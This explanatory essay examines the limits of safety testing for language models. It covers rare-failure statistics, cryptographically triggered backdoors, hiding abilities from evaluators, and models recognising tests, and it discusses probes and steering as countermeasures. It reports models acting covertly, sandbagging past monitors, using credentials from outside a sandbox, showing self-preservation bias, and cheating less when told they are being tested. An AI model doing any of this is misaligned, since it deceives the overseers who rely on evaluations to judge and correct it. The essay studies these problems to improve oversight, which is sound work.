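Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a harmless answer many times and then a harmful one. Most safety tests collect only one answer or a few per request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied what such tests miss. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small models whose developers had trained them to refuse such requests, and used no tricks to get around the refusals. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

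| Model | One answer per request | 10,000 answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The columns differ in more than the number of attempts, because Angell and colleagues had the models pick the most likely next word every time for the single answers but used random sampling for the 10,000. The automatic grader may also have raised some false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would mark about 63% of requests as having received a harmful answer, even for a model that never gave one. The much lower figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the grader didn't flag that model's harmless answers this often, but it could have made more mistakes on other models' answers.

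By the rule of three, 3,000 clean answers still limit the average failure rate to 0.1% if the requests are representative and the model answers each one at its normal settings. But some requests can be much riskier than the average, and a user who wants a harmful answer can keep asking. If a request has a one in 1,000 chance of a harmful answer, someone who sends it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. Even a very low average failure rate adds up across many users. Angell and colleagues point out that at a million requests a day, a failure rate of one in a million produces about one harmful output a day.

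To measure such rates with fewer answers, Angell and colleagues adapted importance sampling, an established statistical method for estimating the chance of rare events. They made an unsafe copy of the model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations, which made harmful answers more common. They then sampled answers from the copy and weighted each harmful one by how likely the original model was to give it, compared with the copy. If the copy gives an answer with probability 1% and the original with probability 0.001%, each occurrence counts as one thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate failure rates of around one in 10,000. The estimate can be too low if the original gives some kinds of harmful answer that the copy seldom produces.

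Nazeri and colleagues also steer a model towards harmful answers, but they add up the exact probabilities that the original model gives to the harmful answers they find. The total can't exceed the true failure rate, so it can justify failing a model but never passing one. Both methods need more than black-box access. They also start from a request that the tester already has, so they can find rare answers to that request but not the rare requests that cause failures.

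### Why testing alone cannot show one failure in a billion

Engineers of aircraft controls faced the problem of very rare failures decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. This limit is reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has several critical systems.

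In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing a similar requirement would take. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. It would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing, so a tester with one copy would wait about 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would be 114 years, and one failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

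Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a tester should believe after a clean run. For a tester who starts with no view about the failure rate, the chance that a program runs for a further t hours without failing, after t₀ hours without failure, is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, this probability is one half. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, but the chance of another million is only about 0.1%. A tester would need to observe a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of another billion.

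A tester can justify more confidence by starting with a good reason to expect reliability, but most of that confidence then comes from the prior reason rather than the tests. In one of their examples, a tester can run 1,000 hours of tests and wants to conclude that the system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. To reach that conclusion, the tester must already have believed in roughly that level of reliability before testing.

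A developer's record is one possible reason. Suppose its last ten products all turned out to be reliable enough. For a tester with no earlier view, Littlewood and Strigini's formula puts the chance that the next one will be too at (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%. That leaves about an 8% chance that it won't be, even on the generous assumption that the new product is just like the old ones.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't close the gap either. Testing tends to find frequent faults first, so each later fix removes a rarer fault and improves reliability less. Butler and Finelli projected a real program's improvement from its failure record. They estimated that testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the one-in-a-billion target, and that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

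These times don't carry over directly to language models. Butler and Finelli acknowledged an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be run quickly in tests, and a developer can run many copies of a language model in parallel. By the rule of three, supporting a bound of one failure in a billion answers takes 3 billion clean trials. If an answer takes ten seconds, 10,000 copies could produce that many in about 35 days. If each trial is an eight-hour agent task, the same copies would need about 270 years.

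Somebody or something also has to judge the results, as Butler and Finelli pointed out. At one minute per answer, one person would need about 5,700 years without a break to judge 3 billion short answers. An automatic grader is much faster, but if it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, people would have 300,000 false alarms to check. And if it never recognised a certain kind of harm, running billions more trials would not help to find it.

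In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that faster and cheaper computers had made far more testing feasible, so other doubts had become more important, such as whether the test equipment and the grader could be trusted. If a tester thinks there is a 1% chance that a fault in the test software makes every run come out clean, more clean runs can't reduce that doubt, because the fault would produce them too.

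Littlewood and Strigini also objected to later authors who credited them with a fixed limit on what testing can show, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. They had set no such limit. The failure rate a tester can claim depends on the system, the testing budget, and the confidence required.

### Failures that depend on a trigger

A trigger is a class of inputs on which a model behaves differently from how it behaves elsewhere. If the trigger is rare in testing and common in use, a clean run can be badly misleading. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, tries to quantify the problem. The setting is as follows:

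- A test input contains the trigger with probability e, and an input in real use contains it with a larger probability d.
- On every input without the trigger, the model's outputs are the same as a safe model's.
- Each output has a loss from 0 (harmless) to 1 (as bad as possible), and L is the difference in average loss between inputs with the trigger and inputs without it.
- The tester sees the outputs from m test inputs and has to estimate the model's average loss in use.

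Tests can miss a failure even when the model isn't hiding anything on purpose. In one of Srivastava's examples, engineers test a self-driving car on very few snowy roads and then sell it to someone who lives in a snowy region.

For random sampling, the argument compares a safe model with one that has the trigger. Their average losses in use differ by at least d × L. With probability (1 − e)ᵐ, none of the m test inputs contains the trigger, and the outputs then give the tester no way to tell the two models apart. The tester has to give the same estimate for both and so must be wrong about at least one. Srivastava proves that, for at least one of the two models, the average error is at least

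(d × L / 4) × (1 − e)ᵐ.

Suppose e is one in a million, d is 10%, L is 1, and the tester sends 10,000 queries. The chance of meeting the trigger at least once is about 10,000 × 0.000001, or 1%. The error bound is (0.1 × 1 / 4) × 0.99, or about 0.025.

Srivastava's lower bound on the tester's error is valid but half as large as it could be, because the proof takes a shortcut. If outputs without the trigger have a loss of 0, the safe model's average loss is 0 and the other model's is 0.1. A tester who has seen only harmless outputs can do no better than guess 0.05, which is wrong by 0.05 whichever model it is.

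Suppose a model fails on one in a million test inputs but on 10% of the inputs it receives in use. If it passes 10,000 trials without a failure, the rule of three puts its failure rate below 0.03% with 95% confidence. That limit is correct for the test inputs, but the failure rate in use is more than 300 times higher because the inputs there don't resemble the ones tested.

The tester would need a million queries on average to hit the trigger. A 95% chance of hitting it at least once takes ln(20)/e queries, or about 3 million, where e is the chance of hitting the trigger on each query. This is the rule of three solved for the number of queries. Hitting the trigger reveals the failure only if the grader recognises the output as harmful.

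#### Testers who choose their queries

A skilled tester doesn't sample at random but uses each answer to decide what to try next. Srivastava's second theorem covers this adaptive approach. It scatters the trigger over the possible inputs with a random mathematical function, so that each new query has the same probability e of containing the trigger, whatever the tester has learned so far. With m queries the chance of finding it is at most m × e, and the error is at least

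(e × L / 4) × (1 − m × e).

This formula contains e where the first had d. In the worked case it gives about 0.00000025, a hundred-thousandth of the bound for random sampling. The bound is so small because a trigger scattered evenly over all inputs is, on average, as rare in use as in testing. The theorem therefore shows that clever questioning can't find a trigger with no pattern, but it doesn't by itself allow d to be much larger than e. Srivastava acknowledges this and relies on cryptography to get the larger gap.

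#### A trigger with a secret key

The cryptographic result uses a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. Every input to the model has two parts, and the model behaves unsafely only if applying the function to the second part gives the first. A random input almost never meets this condition. Someone with the key can calculate a matching second part for any first part, so in use every input can contain the trigger, which makes d equal to 1. A tester with realistic computing power but no key can do almost no better than guess whether the model is safe.

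The result depends on the tester being unable to compute the function in the easy direction, a condition Srivastava says is necessary. Otherwise the tester could pick any second part, calculate the matching first part and trigger the harmful behaviour with one query. The theorem also requires someone to build the check into the model and someone with the key to prepare the inputs, so it describes sabotage rather than a fault that ordinary training would be likely to produce. It assumes that such functions exist, which is a standard but unproven assumption.

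#### What the theorems leave open about ordinary models

All three results concern models that Srivastava built to be as hard to test as possible. They show that no black-box method works on every conceivable model, but Srivastava says they don't imply that typical trained models have such triggers. Ordinary faults usually leave more clues. A model that fails on snowy roads may also do slightly worse in rain, and a tester who notices this can try snow next. Srivastava's models give no such clues, because their outputs are assumed to be identical to a safe model's wherever the trigger is absent.

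Srivastava's paper is a single-author preprint. Its proof of a separate theorem, about testers who can read a model's internals, contains a calculation that Srivastava abandons partway through. The random-sampling result doesn't depend on that proof, and the main steps behind the result are short enough to check by hand.

The worked case requires 3 million queries partly because of where the test inputs come from. If the tester could draw requests from real use, where 10% contain the trigger, 29 requests would give a 95% chance of including it at least once. A developer has no such requests before anyone uses the model, which is one reason to start with a small group of users, as OpenAI did with its model for long tasks.

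## Why identical outputs can come from different internals

In Srivastava's proofs, a dangerous model gives the same outputs as a safe one on every input without the trigger. The mathematician Edward F. Moore showed something similar for much simpler machines, those with a finite number of internal states, in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). For any such machine and any finite experiment on it, some different machine would have given the same results.

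### A turnstile with a hidden fault

A finite-state machine is always in one state from a fixed list. Its current state and the input it receives determine its output and its next state, which may be the same one. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) uses the example of a turnstile that is either locked or unlocked and accepts two inputs, a coin and a push on the bar. A coin unlocks it without any visible response. A push opens the turnstile if it is unlocked and has no effect if it is locked. To complete the example, suppose that it locks again after letting someone through and that extra coins change nothing.

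A second turnstile works the same way, except that a third coin in a row locks it again. It needs three states because the next coin leaves it unlocked if it has taken one coin since the last push, but locks it if it has taken two.

| Inputs, starting from locked | First turnstile | Second turnstile |
|---|---|---|
| Push | Stays shut | Stays shut |
| Coin, push | Opens | Opens |
| Coin, coin, push | Opens | Opens |
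| Coin, coin, coin, push | Opens | Stays shut |

If a tester resets both turnstiles before each test and tries all eight sequences of three inputs, the two turnstiles give identical results. Of the 16 sequences of four inputs, only the one in the last row exposes the fault. Even running all 16 wouldn't expose a third turnstile that locks on the fourth coin. Vaandrager and Melse argue more generally that if the longest test has N inputs, a faulty machine can follow its specification for the first N inputs and then depart from it.

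A faulty machine that passes every test doesn't have to be large. According to a theorem in *Intrinsic Properties of Complete Test Suites* (2015), if the specification has s states and the shortest complete test has n inputs, some faulty machine with at most (n + 1) × s states passes every test. In the paper's example, the specification has two states and the shortest test has three inputs, so the limit is eight states. Four of those are unreachable, so a faulty machine with four states passes.

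Moore's machines behave differently when given the right input, whereas the programs behind Weyuker's antiextensionality axiom compute the same function in different ways. For safety, a difference in behavior that has not yet appeared is usually more worrying than a purely internal one.

### The exception for machines of limited size

Vasilevskii in 1973 and Chow in 1978 independently showed that a finite set of tests can prove that a machine matches its specification if the tester knows the maximum number of states it could have. For the turnstile, the eight sequences of three inputs are enough if the machine has at most two states. If it might have three, the tester needs the 16 sequences of four inputs, which include the one that exposes the faulty turnstile. Each additional possible state adds one input to each sequence and doubles the number of sequences.

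More generally, the number of tests that Chow's method needs is on the order of

n² × d^(e+1),

where n is the number of states in the specification, d is the number of possible inputs and e is the number of extra states that the real machine might have. The formula comes from *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022), which also notes that the exponential part is unavoidable. Moore's own example, which Yannakakis (2006) repeats, shows why. A combination lock with n states opens only after the right sequence of n − 1 inputs, and a tester who doesn't know the sequence may have to try them all. With ten digits and seven states, that means a million combinations.

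The tester also has to know the limit, and a black-box tester usually has no good way to find it. Vaandrager and Melse call the assumption of only a few extra states unrealistic, because every yes-or-no variable a programmer adds can double the number of states. A turnstile with one extra byte of memory could have 512 states. Trying every sequence long enough to rule out a fault would then take 2⁵¹³ tests, a number with 155 digits.

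Vaandrager and Melse therefore limit how far away the extra states can be, instead of their number. The tester starts from the states that a known set of input sequences reaches, and assumes that every other state can be reached from one of these with at most k more inputs. They prove that two established test-generation methods catch every fault under this assumption, even though the number of extra states it permits grows exponentially with k. The faulty turnstile meets the assumption with k = 1, since its third state is one coin away from a known state. But the tests still can't reach a fault that lies behind a secret sequence of 100 inputs.

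The exception doesn't help in practice with language models. A model has a finite size and accepts prompts of limited length, so in principle the number of prompts to test is finite. But if its vocabulary has 50,000 pieces of text, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of only ten pieces. Testers instead have to assume that the model treats similar prompts alike, which is usually reasonable but fails when a specific trigger in the prompt changes the model's behavior.

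### What an evaluator cannot tell apart

Moore's result concerns inputs that nobody tried. A tester can also miss a difference between models on inputs they did try, if the tester or grader can't tell the models' replies apart. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) builds a theory of testing on this limitation. It is a single-author preprint from October 2026, but its central proofs are short and follow directly from the definitions.

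Mahran sorts all possible inputs into groups, with two inputs in the same group if an agent can't tell them apart. The agent can be a model, an automatic grader or a person. One agent is sharper than another if it separates every pair of inputs the other does and at least one more. The main assumption is that an agent always gives the same reply to two inputs in the same group.

In Mahran's example, the inputs are 20 worked solutions to a problem. For each final answer from 0 to 9, there is one solution with valid reasoning and one with flawed reasoning. The judge reads only the final answer, so it can't distinguish the two solutions that share one. It sends a solution to a model and accepts any reply that it can't distinguish from what it sent, which here means any solution with the same final answer. Mahran calls this the echo test and considers four models that might take it.

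| What the model perceives | How it replies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning and the answer | With a valid solution that has the same answer | Passes on all 20 |
| Only the answer | With a valid solution that has the same answer | Passes on all 20 |
| Only the answer, mistaking 8 for 3 | The same way to an 8 as to a 3 | Fails on at least one of the two answers |
| The reasoning and the answer, mistaking 8 for 3 | The same way to an 8 as to a 3, if the reasoning is alike | Fails on at least one of the two answers |

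The first model sorts solutions into finer groups than the judge does, and the second model doesn't, but both give identical replies. The first model can imitate the second because each of the first model's groups lies inside one of the judge's groups. It works out which of the judge's groups the solution belongs to, then gives the reply the second model would give. Because the replies are identical, the judge can't find the difference by asking more questions, and neither could a better judge who saw only the replies.

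The third model's weakness will show in its outputs if the judge tries both an 8 and a 3. The model can't distinguish the two digits, so it gives both the same reply. Since no reply can end in both 8 and 3, the model must fail at least once. A model that can distinguish the digits could still give both the same reply, but this model has no way to give them different ones.

A pass therefore puts a lower limit on what the model can tell apart, but no upper limit. If the judge has tried every input and the model has passed, the model can tell apart at least everything the judge can, and possibly more.

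Suppose the judge gets help from a second observer who reads only the reasoning, which the judge couldn't see. The first model could now pass the stricter test and prove that it reads the reasoning. If it keeps replying with valid solutions instead, it fails on all ten flawed ones, as the second model does. The better evaluation can show more of what a cooperating model is able to do, but it still can't distinguish a model that is hiding an ability from one that lacks it.

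#### Applying this to modules A and B

A model passes the echo test by showing an ability, but it passes module B by scoring low on hacking tasks. A high score on B shows that the model has at least that much hacking skill, provided it didn't cheat or get lucky. A low score doesn't rule out greater skill, because a more skilled model could have given the same answers. Similarly, a clean run on module A shows that the model can respond harmlessly to those 1,000 requests, but not that it is unable to respond harmfully to them.

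Asking the model about its abilities doesn't remove the problem. If a model falsely claims it can tell two inputs apart, a test on both will expose the claim, but if it falsely claims it can't, no test of its behaviour will disprove this, because the model can answer as if the inputs were the same.

Testers usually blame an unreliable low score on too little elicitation, and respond with better prompts or more attempts. Mahran's theory implies that these methods can't expose a model that keeps perfectly imitating a weaker one. They can succeed only if they break the imitation, for instance if a new prompt draws out a better answer than the weaker model would have given. A more sensitive grader can also expose an imitation that matched the weaker model only in ways the previous grader could detect.

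#### What the theory assumes

The echo test catches every weak model only if the tester tries both members of each pair that the model confuses. That is easy with 20 inputs, but nobody can try every prompt to a language model. Mahran acknowledges this, and the theory gives no estimate of how many queries a tester needs to find a confused pair.

The theory also excludes memory that carries over from one query to the next, so it doesn't cover an agent that writes notes to a file and reads them later. It treats randomness in a model's replies as part of the input. If the tester can't hold this randomness fixed, a weak model can sometimes pass by luck. For two inputs that the model confuses, the chance of passing on both is at most one in four, and the chance of passing all five of five tries at each is at most one in 1,024.

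A more serious limitation is that a model can tell inputs apart without knowing what to do with them. A program that copies its input back passes every echo test, because it gives a different reply to every different input. A language model can copy its prompt too, so an echo test would show that it can distinguish at least a very large number of inputs, but not whether it can hack a server. Only a narrower conclusion carries over to capability tests, which is that a model that can't distinguish two problems with different solutions will get at least one of them wrong.

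Mahran's theorem proves that a rule exists for choosing replies that imitate the weaker model's, but not that a given model could compute it. To do so, the model would have to know how the weaker model behaves, or at least how the weaker model's replies look to the judge. If it made a mistake, its replies would differ from the weaker model's, but that alone wouldn't prove concealment, since they might match those of some other honest model.

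### Whether models behave differently under test

A model can behave well only in tests if something in its input gives the test away. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, treats such clues as a leak of information. The clue might be the format of a prompt, the tools on offer or the lack of any earlier conversation. The February 2026 preprint uses the amount of leaked information to limit how differently a model can behave in tests and in real use:

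gap ≤ B × √(2I).

The gap is the difference between the average harm the model does in tests and in use. B is the most harm one action can do. I, the mutual information, measures how much everything the model has seen reveals about whether it is in a test. If what the model has seen reveals nothing about this, both I and the gap are zero.

Suppose half of all conversations are tests, and the only clue to which ones is right 55% of the time. Then I is about 0.005, and the gap can be at most 10% of B. The limit rises to 20% of B if the clue is right 60% of the time, and to about 86% if it is right 90% of the time. Once I reaches 0.5, the limit equals B and no longer rules out any gap.

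The formula requires that the same action count as equally harmful in a test and in use, and that tests and real conversations be equally common. The theorem as worded omits both conditions. If only 1% of conversations are tests and the model recognises all of them, I is about 0.056 and the formula would limit the gap to 33% of B. Yet the model could behave perfectly in every test and do the greatest possible harm everywhere else, a gap of 100% of B. Testers can avoid this error by calculating I for an equal mix of tests and real conversations, whatever the true proportions are.

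Weak clues about whether a conversation is a test can also add up. If each message contains an independent clue that is right 55% of the time, a model that goes by the majority of 101 clues will be right about 84% of the time. A long agent task may therefore be easier to recognise as a test than a single question, even if no individual step looks suspicious.

#### What researchers have measured

The formula describes the worst possible model, one that exploits every clue. Needham and colleagues, whose work Santos-Grueiro cites, found that current language models can distinguish tests from real conversations significantly more often than chance, even after the researchers removed explicit markers. This shows that the clues exist and that models can use them when asked, but not how often models notice tests unprompted or whether they act on what they notice.

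Apollo Research's figures for Mythos Preview cover cases where the model noticed it was being tested without being prompted, and in those cases unstated awareness was about eight times as common as stated awareness. Counting remarks about tests in a model's written reasoning can therefore greatly underestimate how often it notices them. The activation-based figure isn't exact either, because it depends on how well researchers can recognise such awareness inside the model.

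Apollo Research's experiment with o3 is better evidence about behaviour, because removing passages about being evaluated from the model's written reasoning nearly doubled its rate of covert actions. If o3 in real use behaved like o3 without those passages, the rate measured in the original test would be little more than half the true rate. Editing the reasoning may have had other effects, and o3 could still have been aware of the evaluation without writing it down, so the effect of complete unawareness might be larger or smaller.

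Tice and colleagues observed a similar effect on performance in an experiment that Mahran discusses. They told the model Mistral Large to do its best on a test, but let it find a developer's note that gave it a reason to do badly, and it underperformed. When they removed a phrase saying that its answers were being monitored, it returned to full performance. The result comes from one model in an artificial situation, and the researchers didn't establish why it underperformed.

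#### Training a model to ignore the clues

Santos-Grueiro tried to reduce the leak by changing the model. The experiments used two small open models, one Qwen and one Llama, that behaved badly when a particular clue appeared. In one case, the model agreed with a false claim when the user was a flat-Earther but not when the user was a scientist. In another, it wrote insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. In the third, it revealed a memorised secret in "debug mode".

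Further training then rewarded the model for doing its task while making the clue harder for a probe to read from its final layer. This could stop the bad behaviour without harming performance on the related task. But the probe's accuracy and the model's behaviour often did not change together. In the flat-Earth case with Qwen, the probe's accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, while the model still agreed with the false claim. Only stronger training pressure stopped it from agreeing. With the insecure code, the behaviour stopped even though the probe could still read the clue. In some runs, the behaviour disappeared and then came back as the pressure increased.

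These demonstrations are very small. For each behaviour, the experiment measured harm with one fixed prompt and a simple text-matching rule. The bad behaviour was also part of the design, so the results can't show how often ordinary training produces models that change their behaviour in response to a clue. They show that a model may still be using a clue that a probe fails to find in one layer.

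### How much weight the possibility deserves

Moore's theorem applies to every turnstile, but that doesn't make testing turnstiles pointless. A faulty turnstile that counts coins would need an extra state, and there is usually no reason to expect one. An argument from possibility alone would undermine all conclusions from finite evidence equally, so it can't be a special reason to distrust language models.

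Worst cases can also be rare. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Automata, experiments with* notes that no algorithm can identify every machine with an unknown number of states, but many of these machines can be identified. It also covers an easier problem, where the tester knows how a machine works and only has to find out which of two states it started in. This can take 999,999 inputs for a machine with a million states, but a sequence of eight inputs is enough for almost all machines of that size with two possible inputs and two possible outputs. These figures support trust in tests of ordinary machines, but "almost all" applies to machines chosen roughly at random. Developers don't choose models that way, and someone who plants a trigger will try to produce one of the exceptions.

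A model that conceals something also has to do several difficult things without a mistake. It has to recognise the test, know which replies will look innocent to this particular evaluator, and produce them every time. Researchers who made models conceal their abilities found that they often fell short:

- Li and colleagues told models to underperform secretly while a second model monitored their written reasoning and answers. Among the attempts that did lower the score, the monitor missed 16–36% when the models knew about it and 2–6% when they didn't. Most models also became less successful at underperforming when they tried to hide it.
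- Hofstätter and colleagues studied models that other training had prevented from showing their full ability. Better prompts were enough to bring it out on multiple-choice questions. On a code-writing task, one kind of model needed fine-tuning.

Mahran discusses both experiments. In the first, a monitor that needed only text caught most of the successful attempts, even when the models knew it was there.

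A model that is aware of a test may still behave badly. o3 acted covertly in 13.2% of cases even when the passages about evaluation were left in its reasoning. If its attempts were independent, fewer than 1 in 1,000 sets of 50 attempts would contain no covert action. METR also found cheating and concealment in GPT-5.6 Sol without access to its activations. Evaluation awareness could have distorted the measured rate in both cases, but it didn't hide the bad behaviour.

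However, these successes don't show how many problems the tests missed. Researchers can count only the failures they catch, and they would record a model that hid its problems perfectly as safe. AI training, unlike turnstile manufacturing, also gives a reason to expect some concealment. If a developer retrains a model each time it fails a test, the retraining favours anything that leads to a pass, including behaving well only when the model recognises a test.

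A calculation with invented numbers shows what is at stake. Suppose that out of every 100 models like the one under test, 80 are safe, 15 are openly unsafe and five are unsafe but conceal it perfectly. Module A catches nine in ten of the openly unsafe models and none of the concealers. The models that pass are

80 + 1.5 + 5 = 86.5.

Of the models that passed, 6.5 are unsafe, or about 7.5%. That is down from 20% before the test, so the pass was useful evidence. But the share of concealers rose slightly, from 5% to 5.8%, because the test removed only other models. Even if further tests removed every openly unsafe model, 5.9% of those that passed would still be unsafe. If there had been only 0.1 concealers per 100 models at the start instead of five, that share would be about 0.1%. People who trust clean test results and people who don't disagree largely about the initial share of concealers,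 and more clean results can't settle that disagreement.

#### Evidence that would change the estimate

It would help to run more experiments like the one with o3 on newer models, with larger changes in awareness. If a model behaves almost the same whether or not it believes it is being tested, there is less reason to suspect that its good results depend on that belief. Because so much awareness goes unstated, these experiments would have to change it inside the model as well as in its written reasoning.

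Developers can also compare how often a model fails in tests and in use. Suppose a model has no failures in 3,000 tests but 30 failures in 10,000 similar requests from customers. By the rule of three, the test results suggested a failure rate of at most 0.1%, but the rate in use is 0.3%. Either the test requests were unlike the real ones, or the model behaved differently because it was in a test. To find out which, the developer can replay the 30 requests several times in the test set-up. If the model still fails on them at a similar rate, the original test requests were unrepresentative. If the failures mostly disappear, something about the set-up is changing the model's behaviour. This method works only for failures that somebody notices in use.

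A third source of evidence is an experiment in which researchers deliberately build models that hide their skills and count how many a test module catches. Mahran points out that the experiment also needs weak models that hide nothing. If the module flags 80 out of 100 models that are hiding their hacking skills, but also flags 80 out of 100 that never had any, it has detected low scores rather than concealment.

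## How tests on model internals work and where they fail

If a model perfectly imitates a weaker one, testers can't detect this from its replies. But the model still has to use its weights and activations to compute what the weaker one would say. Testers can use a probe to look for signs of this computation. They can also change the model through steering, fine-tuning or added noise, and see whether its behaviour changes.

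### Probes

A language model reads text in short pieces called tokens. For each token, every layer of the model produces a list of activations, usually thousands of numbers long, and a probe condenses these lists into one score. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) measures how strongly a model represents being in a test. It does so in three steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record one layer's activations for every token.
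2. Multiply each token's activations, number by number, by the probe's own fixed list of numbers, and add up the results. This gives one score per token.
3. Average the scores over all the tokens.

A common way to get the probe's list is to run the model on test prompts and ordinary prompts, then subtract the average activations on the ordinary prompts from those on the test prompts. Suppose a layer had only two activations per token, and they averaged (3, 1) on test prompts and (1, 1) on ordinary ones. The difference is (2, 0), so a new token with activations (2.5, 4) scores 2 × 2.5 + 0 × 4 = 5. The second activation has no effect because its average was the same on both sets of prompts.

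Module C works the same way with honest and deceptive statements. Before choosing its threshold, testers check how well the scores separate labeled examples. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a random example with the property scores higher than a random example without it. A perfect probe gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* calculates the AUROC for every layer, on a dataset unlike the one used to build the probe. It then plots the distance from 0.5 in either direction, so a layer with an AUROC of 0.2 looks as good as one with 0.8. This is a reasonable way to find where a model stores the information, but a probe that ranks examples backwards would make module C pass the wrong transcripts.

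Averaging over tokens can also hide a short lie in a long transcript. If 20 tokens out of 2,000 score 5 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.05, and a threshold of 1 would miss the lie. Using the highest token score instead would catch it, but an honest transcript of the same length would have 2,000 chances to set off a false alarm.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a more elaborate method that Anthropic uses. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Transcripts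 with weaker evidence score from 2 to 5 and don't count towards these figures, so the other 57% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts are not all free of awareness.

### Steering

A probe can find a representation that has no effect on what the model does. To test for an effect, researchers change the activations while the model is running and repeat a behavioural test. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) gives the standard formula:

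h′ = h + λv,

where h is the list of activations at one layer, v is the direction that stands for some concept, and λ sets the strength. With activations of (2, 5), a direction of (1, 0) and λ = −3, the model continues its computation from (−1, 5). Researchers can also remove the direction altogether, which in this example leaves (0, 5).

A steering module could suppress the model's representation of being tested and then rerun module A. The model passes if harmful answers don't become noticeably more common. Testers first have to choose the layer and strength of the steering, since weak steering may do nothing and strong steering can damage the model. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* leaves out steering results where more than 10% of the model's outputs were invalid code.

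*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) ran this kind of test on Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, an open model that showed a bias towards its own preservation in 56.7% of cases. Suppressing test awareness left that rate almost unchanged. Inducing awareness lowered it to 39.9%, while words indicating awareness rose from 0.8% to 5.2% of responses, so the model did behave better when it was made more aware of a test. Suppression probably changed so little because there was little awareness to suppress. If so, 56.7% is a fair estimate of how often the model shows this bias when it doesn't suspect a test.

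The same work found a self-preservation rate of only 12.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which voiced awareness of being tested in 42.6% of cases. Either the model has less of the bias, or it hides the bias when it notices a test. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* says researchers can't distinguish these explanations without steering the model, which outside researchers can't do with a closed model.

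#### Steering tests on Claude models

Anthropic's researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in 2025, having seen it become more aware of evaluations during the later stages of training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that they identified internal features that had grown much more prominent during alignment training and steered against some of them. They also used directions from pairs of prompts that described a scenario as fictional or real. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the model then mentioned being tested less often, and its rate of misaligned responses sometimes rose.

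In Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, misaligned behaviour rose again under suppression. *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky's Case*, by savvyoverthinking, reports that the largest increases were in cooperation with human misuse and with harmful system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model. Mythos Preview, released in April, also cooperated more with misuse under suppression, but *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of its system card, describes only limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even with steering, Mythos Preview was misaligned less often than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 were without it. Opus 4.7 followed nine days later, and its deceptive behaviour reportedly rose more sharply under suppression than that of any earlier model. A small effect on deception in one model therefore does not reliably predict a small effect in the next.

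These results affect how to read a pass on module A. If a model cooperates more with misuse when it stops representing its situation as a test, the count of harmful answers in the original run was probably too low. This doesn't show that the model is dangerous. The comparison between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 is also slightly unfavourable to Mythos Preview, because only one of the two had its awareness suppressed.

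For Mythos 5.2, the most test-aware model in the series, cheema complains that the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect that awareness has on behaviour. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that a model is supposed to stay inside. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Better recognition of tests could explain part of the improvement. But Opus 5.5 did so in only 3.3% of scenarios, and its awareness score was almost identical to that of Mythos 5.1, so models can differ about sixfold on this test for reasons other than awareness.

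An outside experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Fable 5.2 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2. In one environment that tempts models to cheat, adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative and chose this added line because it looked the most telling, so the effect elsewhere may be smaller. Still, a model that cheats a fifth as often when told it is being tested could easily look much safer in evaluations than it is.

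#### When steering changes nothing, or too much

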